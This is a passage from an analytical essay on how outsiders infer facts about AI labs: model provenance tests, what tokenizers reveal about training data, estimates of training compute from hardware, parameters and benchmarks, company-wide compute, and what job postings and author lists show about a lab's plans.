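Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had trained it entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had followed the rules for using other people's open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Using open-source code would explain the copyright line but not the correlation. HonestAGI's paper then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy was still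 available. The denial and the deletion are little evidence of who was right. Unlike Upstage, Huawei did not settle the matter by showing its training records publicly, so the accusation remains unproven.

### Testing a model through its answers

All these tests require the weights, which developers of closed models don't release. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the models' outputs. The idea is that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the fine-tuned model will often continue a random piece of text in the same way as its parent.

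Unrelated models sometimes agree too, because a prompt may have only one sensible next word. The test therefore includes control models that are known not to be the parent. Suppose a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent on 55% of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 40%. The margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each additional control adds a comparison that could mislead by chance, so the test corrects for the number of comparisons.

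The choice of controls matters more than the calculation. Even if no one copied any weights, two models may agree unusually often because their developers used the same data or because one lab trained its model on the other model's answers. Good controls would include models with a similar training history, but labs seldom reveal enough about their data for outsiders to identify them.

A more recent problem is that a model's style depends on the conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that could start a conversation with the model a customer has paid for and then switch to a cheaper one. A classifier that recognises models by their text detected DeepSeek at a rate of 0.97 under normal conditions, but only 0.72 when DeepSeek took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet and imitated the style of the earlier turns.

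Tests that send the model special questions had the opposite problem. When Tian set their thresholds on fresh conversations and then used them on long ones, the tests wrongly flagged models that had not been substituted, in the worst case every time. Tian instead gives the claimed model the same conversation, collects several replies, and checks whether the reply under test ranks as an outlier among them. On two closed models, this method raised a false alarm 5.6% of the time. It caught 81% of substitutions after four turns.

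The same precaution applies to identifying an anonymous model such as Ox Alpha from its writing. If the conversation already contains text by Claude, the model's resemblance to Claude is almost no evidence of its identity.

### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

A model is also built from the text it learned from. Labs rarely describe this text in detail, but an open-weight model has to come with its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Most labs build the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most common pair of neighbours in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so the list is a ranking of what was common in the lab's sample.

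Each merge limits what the sample can have contained. Take a sample that is a mixture of English and French, with English making up a share s. The frequencies below are invented, in occurrences per thousand pairs of letters:

| Pair | In English | In French |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| ou | 10 | 20 |
| qu | 1 | 9 |
| wh | 6 | 0 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ou", then "th" must have been at least as common in the mixture:

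30s + 2(1 − s) ≥ 10s + 20(1 − s), so s ≥ 0.47

If it merged "qu" before "wh":

s + 9(1 − s) ≥ 6s, so s ≤ 0.64

English therefore made up between 47% and 64% of the sample. A real tokenizer supplies thousands of these inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the mixture that fits them best. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to estimate that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code.

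Inferring a model's training data from its tokenizer assumes that the lab trained both on the same mixture of text. A lab may instead add extra text in rare languages to the tokenizer's data so that the tokenizer handles them efficiently, or reuse an old tokenizer for a model trained on quite different data. Labs also borrow one another's tokenizers, so a shared vocabulary is poor evidence of shared weights.

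OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a partial check. Their tokenizer extends the one OpenAI made for GPT-4o. Chinese speakers had noticed that several of the longest Chinese tokens in the GPT-4o tokenizer were advertising phrases from gambling and pornography sites. On its own, this shows only that the phrases were common in the sample used to build the tokenizer.

The weights of gpt-oss provide more evidence because every token has its own row in the embedding table. Training commonly includes a small, constant pull on all weights towards zero. If a token never appears in the training text, nothing counteracts the pull and its row shrinks. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), Lennart Finke looked for such rows and found that the smallest belonged mainly to reserved tokens that have no use in ordinary text, whereas some of the adult-site phrases had large rows. Finke concluded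 that the model had met these phrases during training. The embedding table would look much the same whether OpenAI collected them from the sites themselves or from the lists of spam terms that programmers publish on GitHub.

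## Estimating training compute from papers and hardware

The amount of text a model learned from is also one of the numbers outsiders need to estimate its training compute. Training compute is a rough guide to what a lab spent on a model and, among models built with similar methods, to how capable it is. It is measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training today's large models takes more than 10²⁴ of them.

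A few labs publish their models' total training compute. For the others, Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models, estimates it from the hardware the lab used, from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from benchmark scores. If a lab discloses enough for two of these methods, an analyst can check one against the other.

### From chips and hours

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each chip, but in a training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that they actually reach. This gives the formula:

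compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database's methods, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2020 to generate pictures. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 100 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for 25 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation:

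2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI disclosed only the type of chip and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation, and assuming 50% would have changed its estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. It also assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company would probably have used it in 2020. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a wrong guess about the number format can matter more than a wrong guess about utilisation. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format, and Epoch AI reckons that the format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

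Estimates based on GPU-hours also depend on what a lab counts as an hour. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has a table of GPU-hours that, for one stage, counts all the time the developers had the cluster reserved, including startup and recovery from failures. Applying a normal utilisation rate to those hours would overestimate the compute.

Sometimes a lab reveals only the cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, but the analyst also has to guess that price.

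### From parameters and tokens

If the model's size and the amount of training text are public, an analyst can count the operations directly:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. If the lab trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

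The formula is a simplification that can overestimate compute for small models, such as the original 2017 transformer. Epoch AI added up that model's arithmetic layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 7.5 billion tokens. With 213 million parameters, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third too much. Most of the difference comes from the embedding tables, which hold about 61 million parameters but involve looking up rows rather than multiplying. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Embeddings are a much smaller share of most large models, so the error is usually minor for those.

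The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another during attention, which grows with the length of the text. And it assumes that every token passes through the same number of parameters, which is no longer true of designs like DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

For many open-weight models, though, it works well. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

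6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's August 2026 table of models lists exactly this figure, so anyone with DeepSeek's paper can reproduce the entry.

DeepSeek V3 allows a better test, because DeepSeek reported both its token count and its chip-hours. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put an H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have done:

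2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The utilisation was therefore about 33%, within the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the hardware's peak speed is higher, so utilisation measured against that peak was lower. Still, the two methods agree about as well as one could hope.

### How much text gpt-oss-120b implies

The agreement is much worse for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours of training but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens". The H100 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H800. At 40% utilisation:

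2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The parameter formula should give the same total for the same training run. The model has 5.13 billion active parameters, so we can solve for the missing number of tokens:

3.0 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) = 97 trillion tokens

That is about three times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, for a model with roughly a tenth of the active parameters. Other assumptions give very different answers. For example, assuming 8-bit training doubles the result, because the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

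| Utilisation | Tokens if 16-bit | Tokens if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 trillion | 49 trillion |
| 15% | 36 trillion | 73 trillion |
| 30% | 73 trillion | 146 trillion |
| 40% | 97 trillion | 194 trillion |
| 50% | 121 trillion | 243 trillion |

Epoch AI lists the model at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach that in 2.1 million H100-hours, the chips would have to average 66% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high, or 33% of their 8-bit peak, which is normal. Epoch therefore seems to have assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and its estimate implies about 159 trillion training tokens. OpenAI mentions a 4-bit format in the model card, but only for post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions), and an H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic any faster than 8-bit.

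A total of 100 trillion tokens or more is plausible if it counts all the text the model processed, including repeats. A small model costs little to run, so a lab that expects people to use it heavily has a reason to train it for much longer than its size would normally justify. It is hard to believe that the training data contained that much distinct text, and "trillions" would be an odd way to describe it. The simplest explanation is that the model trained on the same text more than once, since 25 trillion tokens read four times would count as 100 trillion.

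Utilisation may also have been well below 40%. The model uses only four of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, so the chips have to store and move a very large model to do the arithmetic of a small one. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on H800s, which have slower connections than H100s. At 15%, the 16-bit estimate is 36 trillion tokens, close to what DeepSeek reported for V4-Pro.

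Some of the hours may have gone to work that the parameter formula doesn't count. OpenAI gives the 2.1 million figure in a section about pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, but "training run" could also include reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu put utilisation in that stage at 20% at most. Labs also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which raises the arithmetic from 6 operations per parameter to about 8. The formula also omits attention, but this adds at most about 12% at the model's original text length of 4,096 tokens.

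The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours and has 3.61 billion active parameters, so the same calculation at 40% utilisation gives about 14 trillion tokens, which is quite ordinary. If the two runs had the same utilisation, the larger model processed around seven times as many tokens, so low utilisation alone can't explain the whole difference. OpenAI may have repeated the data more often for the larger model, or trained the smaller one partly to imitate it, which takes less text. I think the most likely explanation is moderately low utilisation combined with repeated data, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle it.

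### From benchmark scores

Labs that keep a model's size, data and hardware secret still publish its test scores, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI therefore collects models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

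The curves are S-shaped, because scores can't go below zero or above 100%. As an invented example, let x be the number of powers of ten in the compute, so that x = 25 means 10²⁵ FLOP:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

Solving for x gives:

x = 25 + ½ ln(score / (1 − score))

A benchmark score of 50% corresponds to an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and a score of 52% raises that estimate by about 10%. But going from 95% to 97% raises the estimate by 84%. Near the top of a benchmark, a couple of lucky answers can change the estimate a great deal, so estimating compute from scores requires tests that are still difficult for the models.

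To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek V2 was 4.6 times too high. The published test has only seven comparisons, four of them involving Meta's Llama 3 family, so even the average error is uncertain.

All these models also had known compute, which usually means their developers were fairly open. The method is mainly useful for secretive labs, whose techniques may be different. In mid-2025, Epoch AI used benchmarks to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By August 2026, Epoch AI's table listed it at 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as much. The same table had no compute figure for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Epoch AI had estimated all three from benchmarks a year earlier.

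Better training methods cause the opposite error. If a new model reaches a score with half the compute older models needed, the old curve overestimates its compute by a factor of two. Epoch AI limited its curves to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, and made no benchmark estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was too recent for the curves.

Reasoning models are even less suitable. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. The invented curve above would have put o1's training compute at 4.4 times GPT-4o's, because it attributes the whole improvement to training compute, including any that came from training the model to reason for longer before answering.

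Estimating compute from benchmark scores can also make later analysis circular. If a researcher uses a dataset containing such estimates to study how closely benchmark scores follow compute, the relationship will look stronger than it is, because those estimates were derived from it. Epoch AI warns against this and records how it made each estimate, so users can filter out the affected models.

### How far to trust an estimate

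Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. The label applies to the least certain of the figures recorded for a model's compute, parameters and training data.

| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The lab reports everything except utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | The number format or another important detail is also missing |
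| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

The factors apply in both directions, so the intervals are wider than they may sound. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the label "Speculative", which means anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷, almost a thousandfold range. The bottom of that range is less than half the estimate for gpt-oss-120b, which is implausibly low for OpenAI's flagship model from the same week.

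GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI did not disclose the training hardware or duration, so Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports for both. An error in either directly affects the compute estimate. However, the August 2026 table labels GPT-4 "Likely", which would mean that its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is accurate to within a factor of 10 instead of 31. The wider interval seems safer for anyone who hasn't checked the original reports.

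Even a speculative figure is often missing for the leading closed models of 2026. In August, the compute column was blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The entry for Claude Fable 5 was labelled "Confident", but the label can't refer to training compute because the row had no compute figure.

These gaps make charts of training compute misleading. The database's explorer shows only models that have an estimate for the quantity being charted. The 2026 models with compute estimates include DeepSeek V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, both far below GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Someone looking only at the chart could wrongly conclude that training runs had become smaller, because the labs with the most compute had stopped revealing enough to estimate theirs. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch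 AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but runs without estimates may have been larger.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Even an exact figure for a training run is easy to misread. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this figure covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

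A month later, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became famous, and many headlines gave about $6 million as the cost of building a model that could compete with OpenAI's. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors thought AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected. But R1 was V3 with further training, which the figure did not cover either. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying chips.

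The number was reasonable as the price of one successful run, but it was mistaken for the price of learning how to do it. Denain and Wu convert compute into dollars by dividing it by a chip's effective speed and multiplying the resulting hours by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. With their range for utilisation, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost between about $4 million and $19 million.

Developers normally leave out the earlier work when they report compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches from its GPU-hours.

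Some of the missing compute goes into other models that a lab uses to train the final one. Epoch AI, for example, counts pre-training and post-training but not the compute used to generate artificial training data or to train a larger "teacher" model that the new one learns to imitate. It lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Maverick using a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for which Epoch AI gave a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 24 times as much.

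### From one training run to a whole company

Denain and Wu tried to measure how much of a company's research compute goes into final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), had to disclose what they spent on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training the models each company released, allowing one quarter between spending and release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

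| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from stock-market documents, so they are better evidence than the shares. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost is for a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the company's total still includes video research. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others. The shares also measure money rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

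Still, final runs are clearly a minority of the spending at all three companies. If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, and V3 was its only final run in the period, the $5.6 million for V3 would imply that DeepSeek spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing in total. DeepSeek released other models around that time, so the real total was probably higher.

The same figures support critics who argue that adding up a company's known models greatly underestimates its compute. In OpenAI's case, even a complete list of final runs would have missed about nine-tenths of its research spending on compute in 2024, and the list is far from complete, because models with blank compute entries add nothing to the sum. The method also distorts comparisons between companies, because the sums are not all too low by the same factor. The share of research compute spending that went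 to final runs was more than twice as high at MiniMax as at OpenAI, so adding up models would make MiniMax look more than twice as big relative to OpenAI as it was.

It is better to estimate a company's total from records of the whole company, such as its power use or its accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five labs. OpenAI is the only one that has disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power, which reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in the building:

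700 × 1.82 × 1.08 = 1,376 watts

At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. The explorer's estimate for OpenAI is higher, at the equivalent of 1.7 million, presumably because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
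| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and everything else. More recent evidence comes from spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

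A company's total compute sets a loose upper limit on the size of its training runs. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100 equivalents for 90 days, at 30% utilisation and 16-bit speed, it could have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI believes that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, which lowers the limit to 2 × 10²⁷. If final runs took only a tenth of the rest, as in 2024, the figure would be 2 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ falls between these last two figures, so we could not tell from OpenAI's total alone whether it had trained a larger model.

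## What job postings and author lists say about a lab's plans

A lab's job adverts reveal more about its plans than its total compute, which doesn't show how the lab intends to use it. To attract the right applicants, the lab has to describe publicly what a job involves. Many of the people it hires later appear in the author lists of its papers.

### How a posting study works

The analyst copies every advert from the labs' careers pages on a single day, because companies take adverts down once they have filled the jobs. The analyst then sorts the adverts into categories, such as research or sales, and can use each category's share of the total to compare labs of different sizes, or the same lab at different dates. Individual adverts can also point to specific projects.

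In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. Sales and related work ("go-to-market") had become the largest category of postings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
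| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The adoption jobs include "forward deployed engineers", who build software inside a customer's business. Denain and Hutcheson infer from the growth in these jobs that customers are struggling to make full use of the labs' products. That is plausible, but large companies often expect this kind of help with any complicated software, and the labs may just be able to afford to provide more of it now.

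More than half of both companies' sales openings were in the United States, which Denain and Hutcheson take as a sign that the US is the companies' main market. Neither company publishes its revenue by country, so outsiders can't check this directly.

### Hints about products and infrastructure

Twenty-one of OpenAI's openings, about 3% of the total, were for work on its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was looking for engineers to oversee the outside firms that design and build its data centres, and for three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. Both labs also wanted people to build simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

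OpenAI had seven robotics openings, some of them about training robots in simulation. DeepMind had nine, and seemed to be working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. It also had two openings for smart glasses. Denain and Hutcheson think job postings are most useful for spotting new projects like these. When a lab hires an engineer for an existing product, outsiders often can't tell whether the job is to extend an old feature or build a new one.

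A lack of job adverts is harder to interpret. xAI had 27 openings for human data work, such as labelling examples, while the other three labs had none specifically for it. Those labs also use human labellers, but tend to hire them through contractors or in less visible ways.

### Checking the OpenAI device

The most detailed prediction was about a consumer device, for which OpenAI had 15 openings. One was for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer" (an ISP turns a camera sensor's signal into a picture) to work on a battery-powered portable device. Others mentioned custom chips and running AI models on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was developing something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

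In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the product was a smart speaker with a camera and a rechargeable battery, which people could carry from room to room. In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) added the shape and likely price. If the press reports are correct, Denain and Hutcheson were right about the camera and battery, but they did not work out that the device was a speaker, or that it would have parts that move on their own to make it seem alive.

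But the prediction was less impressive than it looks. According to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), The Information reported on 20 February, shortly before Denain and Hutcheson collected their data, that the device would be a speaker with a camera, planned for early 2027. Anyone who had seen that report would have known what to look for in the job adverts.

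The first hardware OpenAI shipped was a different product, a small keypad for programmers who use Codex. Denain and Hutcheson's article does not mention the keypad, which OpenAI made with Work Louder, a keyboard company. A partner's engineers can do much of the work on such a product, so the lab may never need to advertise for its own engineers.

### What 1,604 Chinese adverts revealed

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, applied the method to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. They were particularly interested in chips, because US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia.

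In one job advert, ByteDance asked for experience with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running models on its chips. This is strong evidence that ByteDance still uses Nvidia chips, since the skills would be of little use otherwise. In another, it gave preference to people who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese maker. That shows interest in domestic chips but not how many ByteDance uses. Z.ai boasted in an advert that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. The model has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think the labs' largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large ones. The adverts are consistent with this but contain no quantities that could confirm it.

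The start-ups also seemed to be moving beyond rented computing power. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres, DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot was combining public cloud services with its own facilities. Wu and colleagues found no mention in the adverts of renting computing power abroad, a known way around the export controls. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a company that does it has good reason not to mention it.

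The findings on commercial strategy are easier to check, because MiniMax and Z.ai publish accounts.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Main type of go-to-market advert | Marketing | Selling to businesses |
| Largest source of revenue | Consumer products, about 70% in 2024 and 2025 | Running models on customers' own infrastructure, 73.7% in 2025 |
| Revenue from abroad, 2025 | 73% | 9.8% |

The adverts match the financial accounts well. MiniMax also had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in ten more places outside mainland China, which fits its foreign revenue. This gives some support to the similar inference about where OpenAI and Anthropic sell. However, the accounts were already public, so this was not a blind test. Adverts may also show changes that have not yet affected revenue, as when Z.ai looked for someone to win large corporate customers in the United States.

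Wu and colleagues left the other companies out of parts of this comparison. ByteDance and Alibaba may handle sales for their AI teams in other parts of their businesses, and only one of DeepSeek's 47 job adverts was for sales.

US labs asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese labs for 1.6, but the Chinese figure counts some adverts without a stated requirement as zero years. The Chinese average was 3.4 years among adverts with a stated number. Using that average cuts the gap by almost half, from 3.9 years to 2.1, but a real difference remains.

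### Is research under a tenth of OpenAI?

Only 7% of OpenAI's openings were in research, but research could still make up more than a tenth of its staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn against assuming that a lab advertises jobs in the same proportions as it employs people. An advert shows that a company wants to hire, not how many people it already has, and a single "Research Engineer" advert might lead to one hire, ten or none.

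Labs also fill some jobs without advertising them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, notes in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that employers often want very experienced people but may not publicly advertise jobs for them.

A hypothetical example shows how much these problems can matter. A lab has 1,000 staff, half of them researchers, and publishes 100 job adverts. Each research advert leads to five hires, and each other advert leads to one. The lab also recruits 30 researchers without advertising.

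| What the analyst counts | Research | Everything else | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 7 | 93 | 7% |
| People hired through the adverts | 35 | 93 | 27% |
| All new hires | 65 | 93 | 41% |
| All staff afterwards | 565 | 593 | 49% |

Research accounts for 7% of the adverts but almost half of the lab's staff. Adverts could also overstate research's share of hiring, for example if one sales advert led to 20 hires while the research jobs stayed empty. The 7% does support the narrower claim that OpenAI was advertising far more non-research jobs than research jobs in March 2026.

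Even that figure depends on how the jobs are categorised. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article whose author used Claude Code to sort adverts from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, found only seven research openings at OpenAI. If 21 chip jobs were 3% of OpenAI's adverts, Denain and Hutcheson's total was about 700, and their 7% comes to roughly 50 research openings. The counts are from different dates, but the sevenfold difference probably also reflects different definitions of research. The article also puts go-to-market jobs at around 40% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above Denain and Hutcheson's figures. It describes DeepMind as the only lab hiring for hardware, yet predicts an OpenAI device partly because OpenAI was hiring camera engineers.

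The newsletter gives three possible explanations for the seven openings. OpenAI's research teams might be full or might be hiring privately, neither of which would require a change in strategy. Alternatively, the company might have finished with research and moved on to products. The newsletter favours this third explanation, but OpenAI's later release of GPT-6 Astra suggested otherwise.

Comparisons between labs have a further problem. In the newsletter's count, research made up 36% of DeepMind's openings and go-to-market only 6%, but Google's own sales staff sell DeepMind's models. Suppose that Google placed enough adverts for this work to bring DeepMind's go-to-market share up to the other labs' 40%. That would take about 57 more adverts for every 100 that DeepMind has, and research would fall to:

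36 / 157 = 23%

Research jobs would still make up a larger share of DeepMind's postings than of OpenAI's, but DeepMind's apparent focus on research would be more than a third smaller.

### Safety hiring

The number of safety jobs a lab advertises may be a rough indication of how seriously it takes the risks of its models. The 80,000 Hours job board, which covers work that could reduce major risks from AI, listed an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that safety-related openings had become less common at OpenAI over the previous year and more common at DeepMind, but it gave no numbers for either lab.

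The 67% rise partly reflects 80,000 Hours getting better at finding jobs to list. Adverts asking for policy skills became more common after mid-2023, around the time it put AI governance at the top of its career rankings. Demand may have grown, or its staff may have started looking harder for such jobs. This problem affects the comparison between OpenAI and DeepMind less, provided the staff searched both labs' pages equally well.

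The newsletter reported that OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, wasn't hiring publicly. It described this as consistent with OpenAI's decision to disband two safety teams in 2024. However, the newsletter's safety category combines AI safety with ordinary computer security and counts alignment as research, so a lab could double its alignment hiring without raising the share of its jobs classed as safety.

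Axios' *Help wanted* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, in areas from nuclear weapons and explosives to financial scams. Most paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. Axios presented them as a clue to how AI could end civilisation. An Anthropic spokesperson said the specific job titles help the company find the right experts, whom it regularly hires to test models before release. An advert for a nuclear analyst is therefore good evidence that Anthropic wants to guard against nuclear misuse, but almost no evidence that Claude could help someone build a bomb, because the advert would look much the same whether or not it could.

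The number 32 is also hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic says it already employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, so the openings could be a modest expansion, or some may be to replace people who had left. Repeated counts using the same categories would be more useful, especially alongside other measures, such as the share of a lab's papers that are about safety.

### Counting the people behind a paper

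Author lists, unlike job adverts, show some of the people a lab employed. DeepSeek's are unusually informative because several group people by role. Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied DeepSeek's first five papers, from January 2024 to January 2025, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

The V3 paper has 197 authors, but 30 of them worked only on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. Counting everyone as a researcher would overstate the technical team by almost a third. The group listed only under research and engineering grew from 105 people in the V2 paper to 148 in V3, seven months later. This is a fairer measure of growth because both papers used the same categories. DeepSeek's first paper credited 53 people in teams such as annotation and compliance without listing them as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. An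 analyst who compared only author counts would mistake this change in crediting for rapid hiring.

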